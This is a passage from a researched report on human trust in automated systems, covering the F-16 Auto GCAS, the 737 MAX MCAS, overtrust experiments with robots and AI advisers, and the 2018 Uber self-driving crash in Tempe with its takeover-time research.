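When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the jet is clear of the ground. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time. The pilot can also switch the system off beforehand. Two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display as activation approaches.

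The hardest design problem was deciding when the system should take control. In 1997 American and Swedish testers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers concluded from these flights that a pilot will consider an automatic recovery premature if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.

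Earlier efforts had used height above the ground as the criterion. Time worked better because the same 1.5 seconds applied to every aircraft, however well it could manoeuvre. It also let the engineers set a limit on total error. Inaccuracies in the map, the jet's measured position and the predicted recovery could together amount to no more than 1.5 seconds, in which a jet flying at 600 knots covers about 460 metres.

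Waiting this long makes the decision to delegate easy. A pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would already have pulled up, so the human error rate that the machine has to beat under the delegation rule is close to 100%.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Auto GCAS is at roughly level 7, where the machine acts and then reports. Niedober's team asked 15 of the system's engineers for the highest level they would be comfortable with, and 80% chose level 7. So did 65% of the test pilots in a companion study. A conscious pilot is still on the loop because they can abort the recovery, but the system also has to work when the pilot is unconscious and can't intervene.

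### Why preventing a crash comes last

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority. It must do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, it must not impede the pilot, and it must prevent collisions, which is its purpose.

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, a guide to ground collision avoidance software, explains that pilots will turn off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely.

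A system that intervenes less often can prevent more crashes if pilots leave it on more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one system prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off for half of their flights. It then prevents only 49% of crashes overall. A more cautious version that stays out of doubtful cases prevents only 90% when it is on, but pilots leave it on for 95% of flights, so it prevents about 86% overall. The gap widens if pilots switch the first system off for their most dangerous flying, which they have some reason to do because needless activations are most likely during low, aggressive flying.

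Pilots also experience more false activations than genuine ones, for the same reason that false alarms can outnumber real threats on a Patriot crew's screen. Suppose a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flights, and the system activates needlessly once in 10,000. It behaves correctly on more than 99.98% of flights, yet ten of every eleven activations are false. Most pilots who experience an activation will experience a needless one, and few will ever need the system. Most activations will be genuine only if needless ones are rarer than emergencies.

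When engineers adapted the system for the F-35, they tested it on a very low-level flight through West Virginia to confirm that the software gave no false collision warnings (NAVAIR, *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy*, 2019).

### How pilots came to trust it

Test pilots were the first to form a view of Auto GCAS. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 of them at Edwards Air Force Base in California. These pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and the chevrons that helped them anticipate the recovery, which they recognised as the one they had learned in training.

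The test pilots had watched the system work many times and knew the people who built it. A squadron pilot who finds the software newly installed in the jet has much less evidence for judging it. Some of the researchers also belonged to organisations that had developed or tested the system.

Lyons, Ho and others therefore followed operational pilots from 2015 to 2018, sampling about 500 F-16 pilots in all. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

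| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust in the system | Had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and there was a lot of confusion. Early errors made them uncertain, and learning the technical cause mattered to them. Some units flew with the system off, and some switched it off for formation flights, where a sudden pull-up could endanger the next aircraft. The chevrons, the testers' good reputation and an early save counted in the system's favour. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) gave a more positive account of the first-year interviews, reporting that pilots generally received the system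 well.

Lyons identifies one save as the tipping point. In May 2016 a student in an Arizona Air National Guard F-16 fainted during a turn that reached 8.4g, and the jet went into a steep dive. The Aviationist published the head-up display footage in *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the student remembered only starting the practice fight and then waking to the word "recover". By then the system had rolled the jet upright and raised its nose, with a few thousand feet to spare.

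The instructor could not tell at the time whether the student or the software had pulled up, and told Air Combat Command that they worked it out only when they watched the recording after the mission. Without the recording, they might have thought the student had woken up just in time. Such confusion seems to be common. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, says in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that most pilots it has saved did not realise the system had been flying the aircraft.

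Pilots also learned what a recovery feels like by triggering one themselves. The same upgrade added the pilot-activated recovery system, a button that a disoriented pilot can press to make the computer level the jet. Jedick's *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* describes a demonstration in which the pilot rolled upside down at about 20,000 feet, dived at 30 degrees and pressed the button, and the computer took over at once. From the second year of the study, instructors had pilots use the button in training. A pilot who has used it many times will be less alarmed when the computer takes over automatically.

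False activations harmed trust less than the designers' ranking might suggest. In the second year, pilots grew more worried about a new kind of nuisance activation, yet their trust kept rising. By the third year a fix was on its way, and in the meantime pilots understood the problem, could predict when it would occur and had some control over it. An unexplained false activation probably reduces trust far more than one a pilot can predict.

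It is hard to say how much the saves contributed to the rise in trust, because training, familiarity and technical knowledge all improved over the same three years, and there was no comparison group of pilots who hadn't heard about the saves. The number of pilots answering the survey also fell by almost half. If those who stopped answering were mostly sceptics, trust would seem to rise even if nobody changed their mind. But pilots kept bringing up the videos in interviews, and the change from units flying with the system off to near-universal acceptance is too large for the shrinking sample alone to explain.

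### Whether the trust is deserved

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL does not date this count, but it must be from 2019 or later because AFRL also mentions the system's move to the F-35. The count includes one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the jets carried two pilots.

The saves persuaded pilots, but the test flights are stronger statistical evidence of reliability. Before the system entered service, testers flew 141 hours and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If none of those failed, the formula for error-free trials puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.2%. For eleven saves without a failure, the bound would be 24%. A list of saves also leaves out failures, so calculating a success rate would require a count of the crashes that the system should have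 prevented.

The saves are more realistic evidence than the tests because they involved unplanned dives, such as the student's in Arizona. In the tests, alert pilots dived at the ground on purpose, and many of the 1,600 recoveries must have resembled one another.

"Very high and universal" trust also carries a risk. Lyons and colleagues warned in 2015 that pilots who believed the system would always save them might fly more aggressively and might use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year of the field study, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving at a target on the ground and firing the gun), a use that Lyons lists among the signs of acceptance.

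This could be the misuse that the earlier paper warned about, or the chevrons could be helping pilots to pull out in good time. Researchers cannot tell which from surveys of trust, but they could by comparing how low pilots pulled out before and after they had the chevrons.

### A takeover that pilots had not heard of

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner also took control for safety, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents this sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots raised the nose again, MCAS paused for a few seconds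 and pushed it back down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Indonesian crew did not know it existed and could not have trusted it too much or too little.

A false activation also has very different consequences in the two systems. Auto GCAS, whose designers put doing no harm first from the start, would briefly pull an F-16 away from the ground, and the pilot could end the manoeuvre. MCAS repeatedly pushed an airliner towards the ground, and to stop it for good the crew had to diagnose the fault and cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail. Before US regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rose too high, and airlines had to train pilots on it.

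### Where else a machine could take over like this

Auto GCAS has an unusually clear task. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and no pilot wants to hit it, so the software does not have to infer anyone's intent. By contrast, a Patriot computer has to classify unknown objects, and in war someone may be trying to deceive it.

Handing control back is also easier than usual because the jet is by then upright and clear of the ground, so a pilot who has fainted has a few seconds to regain consciousness. A system that controlled the jet for minutes could not count on handing it back in such safe conditions. Pilots' trust in a five-second recovery is therefore weak evidence that they would, or should, trust AI to fly a whole engagement.

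The trade-off is different for airliners, although they seem closer to the F-16. Airline pilots do not face 8g turns that can make them faint, and they fly in pairs. Airliners cannot pull 5g, and even a gentler maneuver, if triggered falsely, could injure passengers who are out of their seats. In 2018 a test pilot who had worked on the system predicted that airliners would have it soon, but Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no such plans.

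The system has spread mainly to other fighters, where the task is almost the same. F-35s began to receive it in 2019. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and to the Growler, an electronic-warfare version of the same jet. Navy squadrons have also tested a related system on the older Hornet. Seapower describes this system as taking over when the pilot no longer has time to respond.

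## Experiments on following a robot's bad advice

F-16 pilots learned to trust a system that worked. Researchers have also studied how people respond to machines that fail, by giving volunteers robots and programs designed to make mistakes and recording who follows them. Experimenters can choose what each volunteer sees the machine do, whereas accident investigators, such as those in the Patriot inquiries, had to infer the crews' trust from their training and actions. In one experiment, everyone followed a robot regardless of how it had performed earlier, while in another, about half of the people stopped following the robot after a single failure.

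### A robot guide in a staged fire

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot to a conference room and read an article there. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. It led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

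Once a volunteer was inside with the door shut, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a fire alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit in red and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was marked with exit signs and was in another direction.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it blunder a few minutes earlier. Robinette had expected those people to refuse. Because there were only 13 of them, the true refusal rate among such people could still be as high as about one in five, by the formula for error-free trials.

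In smaller follow-up studies, the team tried harder to discourage people from following the robot. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the room and a researcher told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture during the fire. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the 26 people in the main experiment, 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups followed the robot.

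Several volunteers said afterwards that the sign on the robot, which lit up in the emergency, had persuaded them. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, trusted technology because they were young, been polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment.

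The robot's advice in the main experiment was also not clearly bad. The robot was pointing to a real exit, and the way the volunteers had come in led through smoke, so even volunteers who had watched it get lost had a fair reason to follow it. The dark room is a much better test of overtrust. Most people who faced it did not take the safe way out, but only some of the 16 were tested this way.

### Why simulations had suggested otherwise

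Robinette's expectation came from earlier on-screen experiments. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments in which people found their way out of a virtual office building twice. Before each round they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot led them straight to the exit, wandered for a long time before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

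In the first experiment, participants would lose a one-dollar bonus if they were slow. In the second, the researchers asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would "survive" only if they got out within a minute.

| | Money bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 106 | 129 |
| Chose the robot in the first round | 85% | 70% |
| Chose it again after it guided them well | 83% | 97% |
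| Chose it again after it failed | 70% | About 50% |
| Said they trusted it after it failed | 40% | 35% |

The last three rows cover only people who had chosen the robot the first time. In the simulated emergency, one failure led half of them to give it up, while the other half chose it again. It made little difference whether the robot had wandered or stopped.

The two situations differed in several ways that could explain the gap. Participants in the on-screen version chose from a menu before the clock started. The researchers had told them that about half of people survived without a robot, and that those with a bad robot typically did not. They had also just watched the robot fail at the same task. The volunteers in the real building had seen the robot fail at a different task, finding a meeting room, and had to decide in front of a smoky hallway without a list of options. The robot's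 sign cannot explain the gap alone, because the robot in the simulated emergency also carried a sign and waved its arms.

In the bonus version, many people used a robot they said they did not trust. Some were curious about it. Others thought a poor guide was still better than searching alone, which is a sound reason to rely on something without trusting it much.

### Random advice on a drone strike

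In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024), volunteers controlled a simulated armed drone and received advice from a robot whose errors they could not see. According to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*, they briefly saw eight photographs of targets marked as friend or foe, then had to decide quickly whether to strike individual targets. After the first decision, the robot gave its opinion and the volunteer made a final choice.

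The robot's opinion was random. According to UC Merced, the researchers had warned the volunteers that the robot could be wrong, but the volunteers did not know that its opinion was random. Nobody told them whether their final choices were correct.

The first experiment had 135 people and the second had 423, according to the Houston Herald. The first compared a robot in the room with one on a screen, and *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports no difference in trust. The second varied how humanlike a virtual robot was, which made a modest difference. The robot swayed about two thirds of the volunteers. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%, according to UC Merced.

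A volunteer who copied the robot every time would score 50%. One who gave way in two disagreements out of three would be right about 57% of the time, assuming that the robot contradicted half of the first choices. The reported accuracy was lower than that, so either people gave way more often, the robot contradicted them more often, or the published figures are rounded. People must also have abandoned some answers they had grounds for, because a pure guess is right half the time whether or not it is changed, and changing only guesses would not have lowered their accuracy.

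Whether the volunteers were foolish to follow the robot depends on how accurate they thought it was. Suppose a volunteer is right 70% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The volunteer should then expect the robot to be right in 63% of their disagreements, and should switch. A robot that answered at random would be right in only 30% of them. The volunteers may have reasoned well from a bad estimate of the robot's accuracy, which they had no feedback to correct. A soldier with a newly issued targeting aid could easily be in the same position.

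### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked which people are most prone to automation bias. Their survey experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, covered 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city residents.

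*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study, uses the same task. Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, a teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

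People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more background showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

The upper end of that curve is less certain than it looks. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the survey's questions about AI correctly. Those questions made up a fifth of the background score, and the rest came from people's experience with AI and how much they had heard about it. The people with the highest scores were therefore mostly familiar with AI, and few could have been experts.

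If the pattern holds, a short introductory course on AI could leave a soldier more prone to automation bias than no course at all. The survey doesn't establish this, because it compared different people at one time and didn't train any of them.

### The opposite error

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. The term became common after 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published a series of forecasting experiments. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and had seen its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

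Rejecting a system's correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The Air Force Research Laboratory looked for a bias specifically against robots. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes a game in which volunteers lent real money to a partner who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes. Some volunteers believed the partner was a person and others believed it was a robot, but all were watching a recording. The partner did well for two rounds and then let the volunteer down in one of three ways: it ran into buildings and missed boxes, collected boxes that paid only itself, or kept money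 it had promised to return.

In the laboratory, volunteers lowered their ratings of the robot more than those of the human after poor performance and selfish collecting, but not after a broken promise. They cut their loans to both partners by about the same amount. When the researchers ran the game online, the human's trustworthiness ratings fell more than the robot's. An earlier experiment in the project, which tested only the broken promise, had found no reliable difference between partners. Alarcon concludes that people are biased against robots, but the bias appeared in some ratings and in none of the loans, and it reversed online.

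Alarcon also reviews older work that more firmly supports a related idea. Many people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors violate their expectations more than a colleague's would. In a 2016 experiment by Ewart de Visser and others, people at first trusted a computer's advice more than a human's, but their trust in the computer fell faster as its reliability declined.

### Why people follow one faulty machine and drop another

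Someone who believes that machines rarely fail can follow one too readily until they notice a failure, and may then stop relying on it too quickly. If this is right, people's reliance on a machine depends heavily on whether they can see its errors.

While preparing their simulations, Robinette, Howard and Wagner found that some robot errors are hard to notice. In one trial version, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. In another, it kept hitting a wall, and people did not realize it was stuck. The researchers discarded both versions because the volunteers could not tell that the robot had failed. The drone volunteers had even less information for judging their robot's advice, since it gave only an opinion and they never learned the right answer. In the staged fire, only an obvious mistake during the emergency itself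 made anyone doubt the robot.

The volunteers who saw the robot get lost on the way to the conference room are harder to explain, because they followed it anyway. They may have thought that a robot could be bad at finding meeting rooms but good at guiding people out of a fire. The researchers wrote that people seemed willing to believe in the robot's stated purpose even after it had made mistakes "in a related task". That belief isn't absurd, since competence does depend on the task, but the volunteers had no evidence that the robot was good at evacuations.

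People also need an alternative to following the robot. In the simulated emergency, they could go alone, with stated odds of about one half. In the building, the familiar way out was full of smoke. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) mentions simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions, so a robot may have less influence when there are other people to copy.

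There is less evidence that time pressure and authority matter. None of these evacuation studies varied time pressure alone, though an alarm leaves less time to think and could make people follow whatever guidance is nearest. A robot's presence in the room made no difference to the drone volunteers, and a humanlike appearance made little difference. If the evacuation robot had authority, it probably came from the robot's apparent job.

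### Whether the results carry over to real danger

The volunteers in the staged fire had agreed to follow a robot, and many people in experiments try to do what they think the researchers want. They could also easily have suspected that a fire during a study wasn't real. Both could have raised the number who followed the robot. The experiment had no human guide for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the same students would have followed a human marshal who had just got lost.

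This objection has less force against the drone experiments. The researchers did not ask the volunteers to agree with the robot, and warned them that it could be wrong. They also showed the volunteers pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Follow-up interviews suggested that people took the decisions seriously. Even so, asking people the same question twice encourages them to change their minds, and a person who wants to get a simulation right is not under the same pressure as one who may kill somebody.

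Real danger might make people more cautious about machines. In the online experiments, 85% chose the robot when a dollar was at stake, but only 70% did when the stake was simulated survival. Many people said they were unwilling to let their survival depend on a machine. The two experiments also used different robots and different examples, so the drop may have other causes. But if a simulated emergency does make people more cautious, fewer people might follow a faulty robot in a real fire than did in the staged one.

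Properly testing whether people follow a robot's bad advice in an emergency would mean frightening them, which limits what researchers can do. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls a live evacuation experiment "a daunting task" and describes a move to virtual reality. This makes it easier to repeat the experiment with larger groups, but participants still know they can leave the simulation by taking off the headset.

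### Future officers compared with civilians

Most of this evidence comes from civilians, who have no training in identifying targets. Kahn and colleagues addressed that gap in May 2025 by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the analysed trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. A second analysis, which counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for AI background, practice scores, age and sex, gave rates of about 8% and 18%. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Neither group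 followed the AI's advice significantly more than the human analyst's, so part of what looks like automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%, about what guessing would give. People who are guessing lose little by copying an adviser. Adjusting for practice scores deals with part of this problem, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also all at one American academy and took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time AI had become much more familiar.

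The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer had not rejected any advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, which is nearly all of them. This problem does not undermine the result on automation bias, because switching to a wrong answer is an error however the other trials are counted.

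Unlike operators in the field, the cadets had no other work to do, were not under fire, and had not spent months watching a system that was nearly always right. Patriot crews also had military training, and it had taught them to trust the computer. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, officers later in their careers, and members of other services.

Such experiments will have to record what people do as well as what they say. The cadets and civilians scored almost the same on a general scale of trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59, but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often.

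## The 2018 Tempe crash and the problem of taking back control

An Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking her bicycle across the road (KPBS, 2019). The car was driving itself, and its operator was there to take over if it went wrong. The operator had held the job for nine months, whereas volunteers in an experiment usually watch a machine for minutes.

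The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, had the car's sensor data and video of the operator's face. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), therefore shows how the handover came too late, with timings almost to the hundredth of a second.

### From first detection to impact

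The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving unit had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, on a road with street lighting. Its software sorted each object it detected into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from how that class usually behaves and how the object had recently moved.

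| Seconds before impact | Metres away | Car's classification of Herzberg | Car's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 99 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 80 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 74 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 51 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
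| 2.6 | 50 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 48 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 22 | Bicycle | In the car's path; car suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 4 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Under 0.5 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others follow from the recorded speeds.

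Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, most of them stationary, even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

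The car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, after covering 85 of the 107 metres. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this pause began. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

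Uber had added the pause to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The F-16's designers had the same worry, but their system acts at the last moment, whereas Uber's car relied on a person to handle the emergency.

Without the pause, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Instant braking with all the grip available on that road could just have avoided the crash, because the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph and had 22 metres left. But Uber also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum allowed, which was longer than the time remaining. Uber later removed the pause and let the braking build up four times as fast.

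### What the operator was doing

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The operator last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The alert had not yet sounded, so it did not prompt her to look up. She turned the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

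The car's video makes the crash look harder to avoid than it was. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 194 metres away. The officer knew what to look for, so the distance would be shorter for an unsuspecting driver.

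A better starting point for judging whether a driver could have stopped is the moment the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of that point. This limit seems cautious, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the whole stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car covers only about half as much ground as one travelling at constant speed for the same time. Allowing 21 metres for braking leaves about 2.6 seconds to react.

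### The safeguards Uber had removed

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car. A second person could have spotted Herzberg, and would also have made the operator less likely to watch television.

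Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The Volvo's automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

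Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The pedestrian system was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about how fast the car would have been going when braking started. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber's engineers solved the radar and braking conflicts after the crash, so the two systems could have worked together.

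Every car also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, though nobody knows how many others they missed. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

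The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan.

### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

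Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating industrial processes can add to their operators' problems. Designers automate a job because they consider operators unreliable, but leave operators the parts the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator's main tasks are then to watch a machine that seldom fails and take over when it does.

Bainbridge drew on older vigilance research, which found that even motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for much more than half an hour. Someone who takes no part in a task also loses situation awareness, a current understanding of what is around them, what it is doing and what will happen next. Researchers call this being out of the loop. It can happen to someone who is formally "in the loop" or "on the loop", because those terms describe a person's authority rather than their awareness.

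Skill at flying or driving by hand also fades without practice, yet people have to take over when conditions are unusual and demand more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

These problems explain only part of what happened in Tempe. The operator had completed this test route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. She had put her phone in place before the car left the garage, and the show was playing from the start, so this was not just a case of attention drifting after half an hour. Months of uneventful driving may have made watching the show seem safe, which is complacency more than tiredness. Fading skill probably played no part, since the NTSB ruled out driving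 experience and knowledge of the system as factors.

Making the car more reliable would not have solved this problem and could have made it worse. The NTSB cites research showing that people are less likely to notice failures in systems that rarely fail. A supervisor who looks away a third of the time may miss about a third of sudden hazards, no matter how rare they are.

### The handover time budget

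All the steps of a takeover have to fit within the warning:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ warning time.

The operator has less time to respond than the time to impact, because the vehicle also needs time to brake. If Uber's car had sounded its alert as soon as it detected the emergency, the operator would have had about a tenth of a second to begin full braking. The alert actually sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop even if the operator had responded instantly.

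How long people need has been the subject of many experiments, nearly all in driving simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies that together gave 520 average takeover times. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within studies showed what lengthened or shortened the time:

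| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Extra or saved distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +27 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +24 m |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | +27 m |
| Alert by sound instead of sight alone | −1.41 s | −28 m |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −20 m |
| Some takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | −12 m |

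The figures for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each. Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, so a slow takeover does not always mean that the driver could not have been faster. They also respond faster with practice, which suggests that laboratory averages are too low for real emergencies, because many experiments test each person several times, while a real driver may face the first takeover in months. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

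Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers without an emergency. They had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitor the system until it signalled them to take over. Those who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. According to Claims Journal (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At Tempe speeds, a car would travel more than 500 metres during the slowest takeover. That driver had no need to hurry, but the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so they could hardly have been a surprise.

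*'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) argues that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers, not just the average. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average takeover time for cars whose drivers must keep watching the road was 2.14 seconds, which is within the 2.6 seconds available after the bend at Tempe. But if individual times have a standard deviation of one second, which is typical of such experiments, and a long tail of slow responses, about a quarter of drivers would need more than 2.6 seconds. Those drivers would still have slowed the car, and some might have noticed Herzberg before the end of the bend, but a system that relies on people to stop in time has to account for them.

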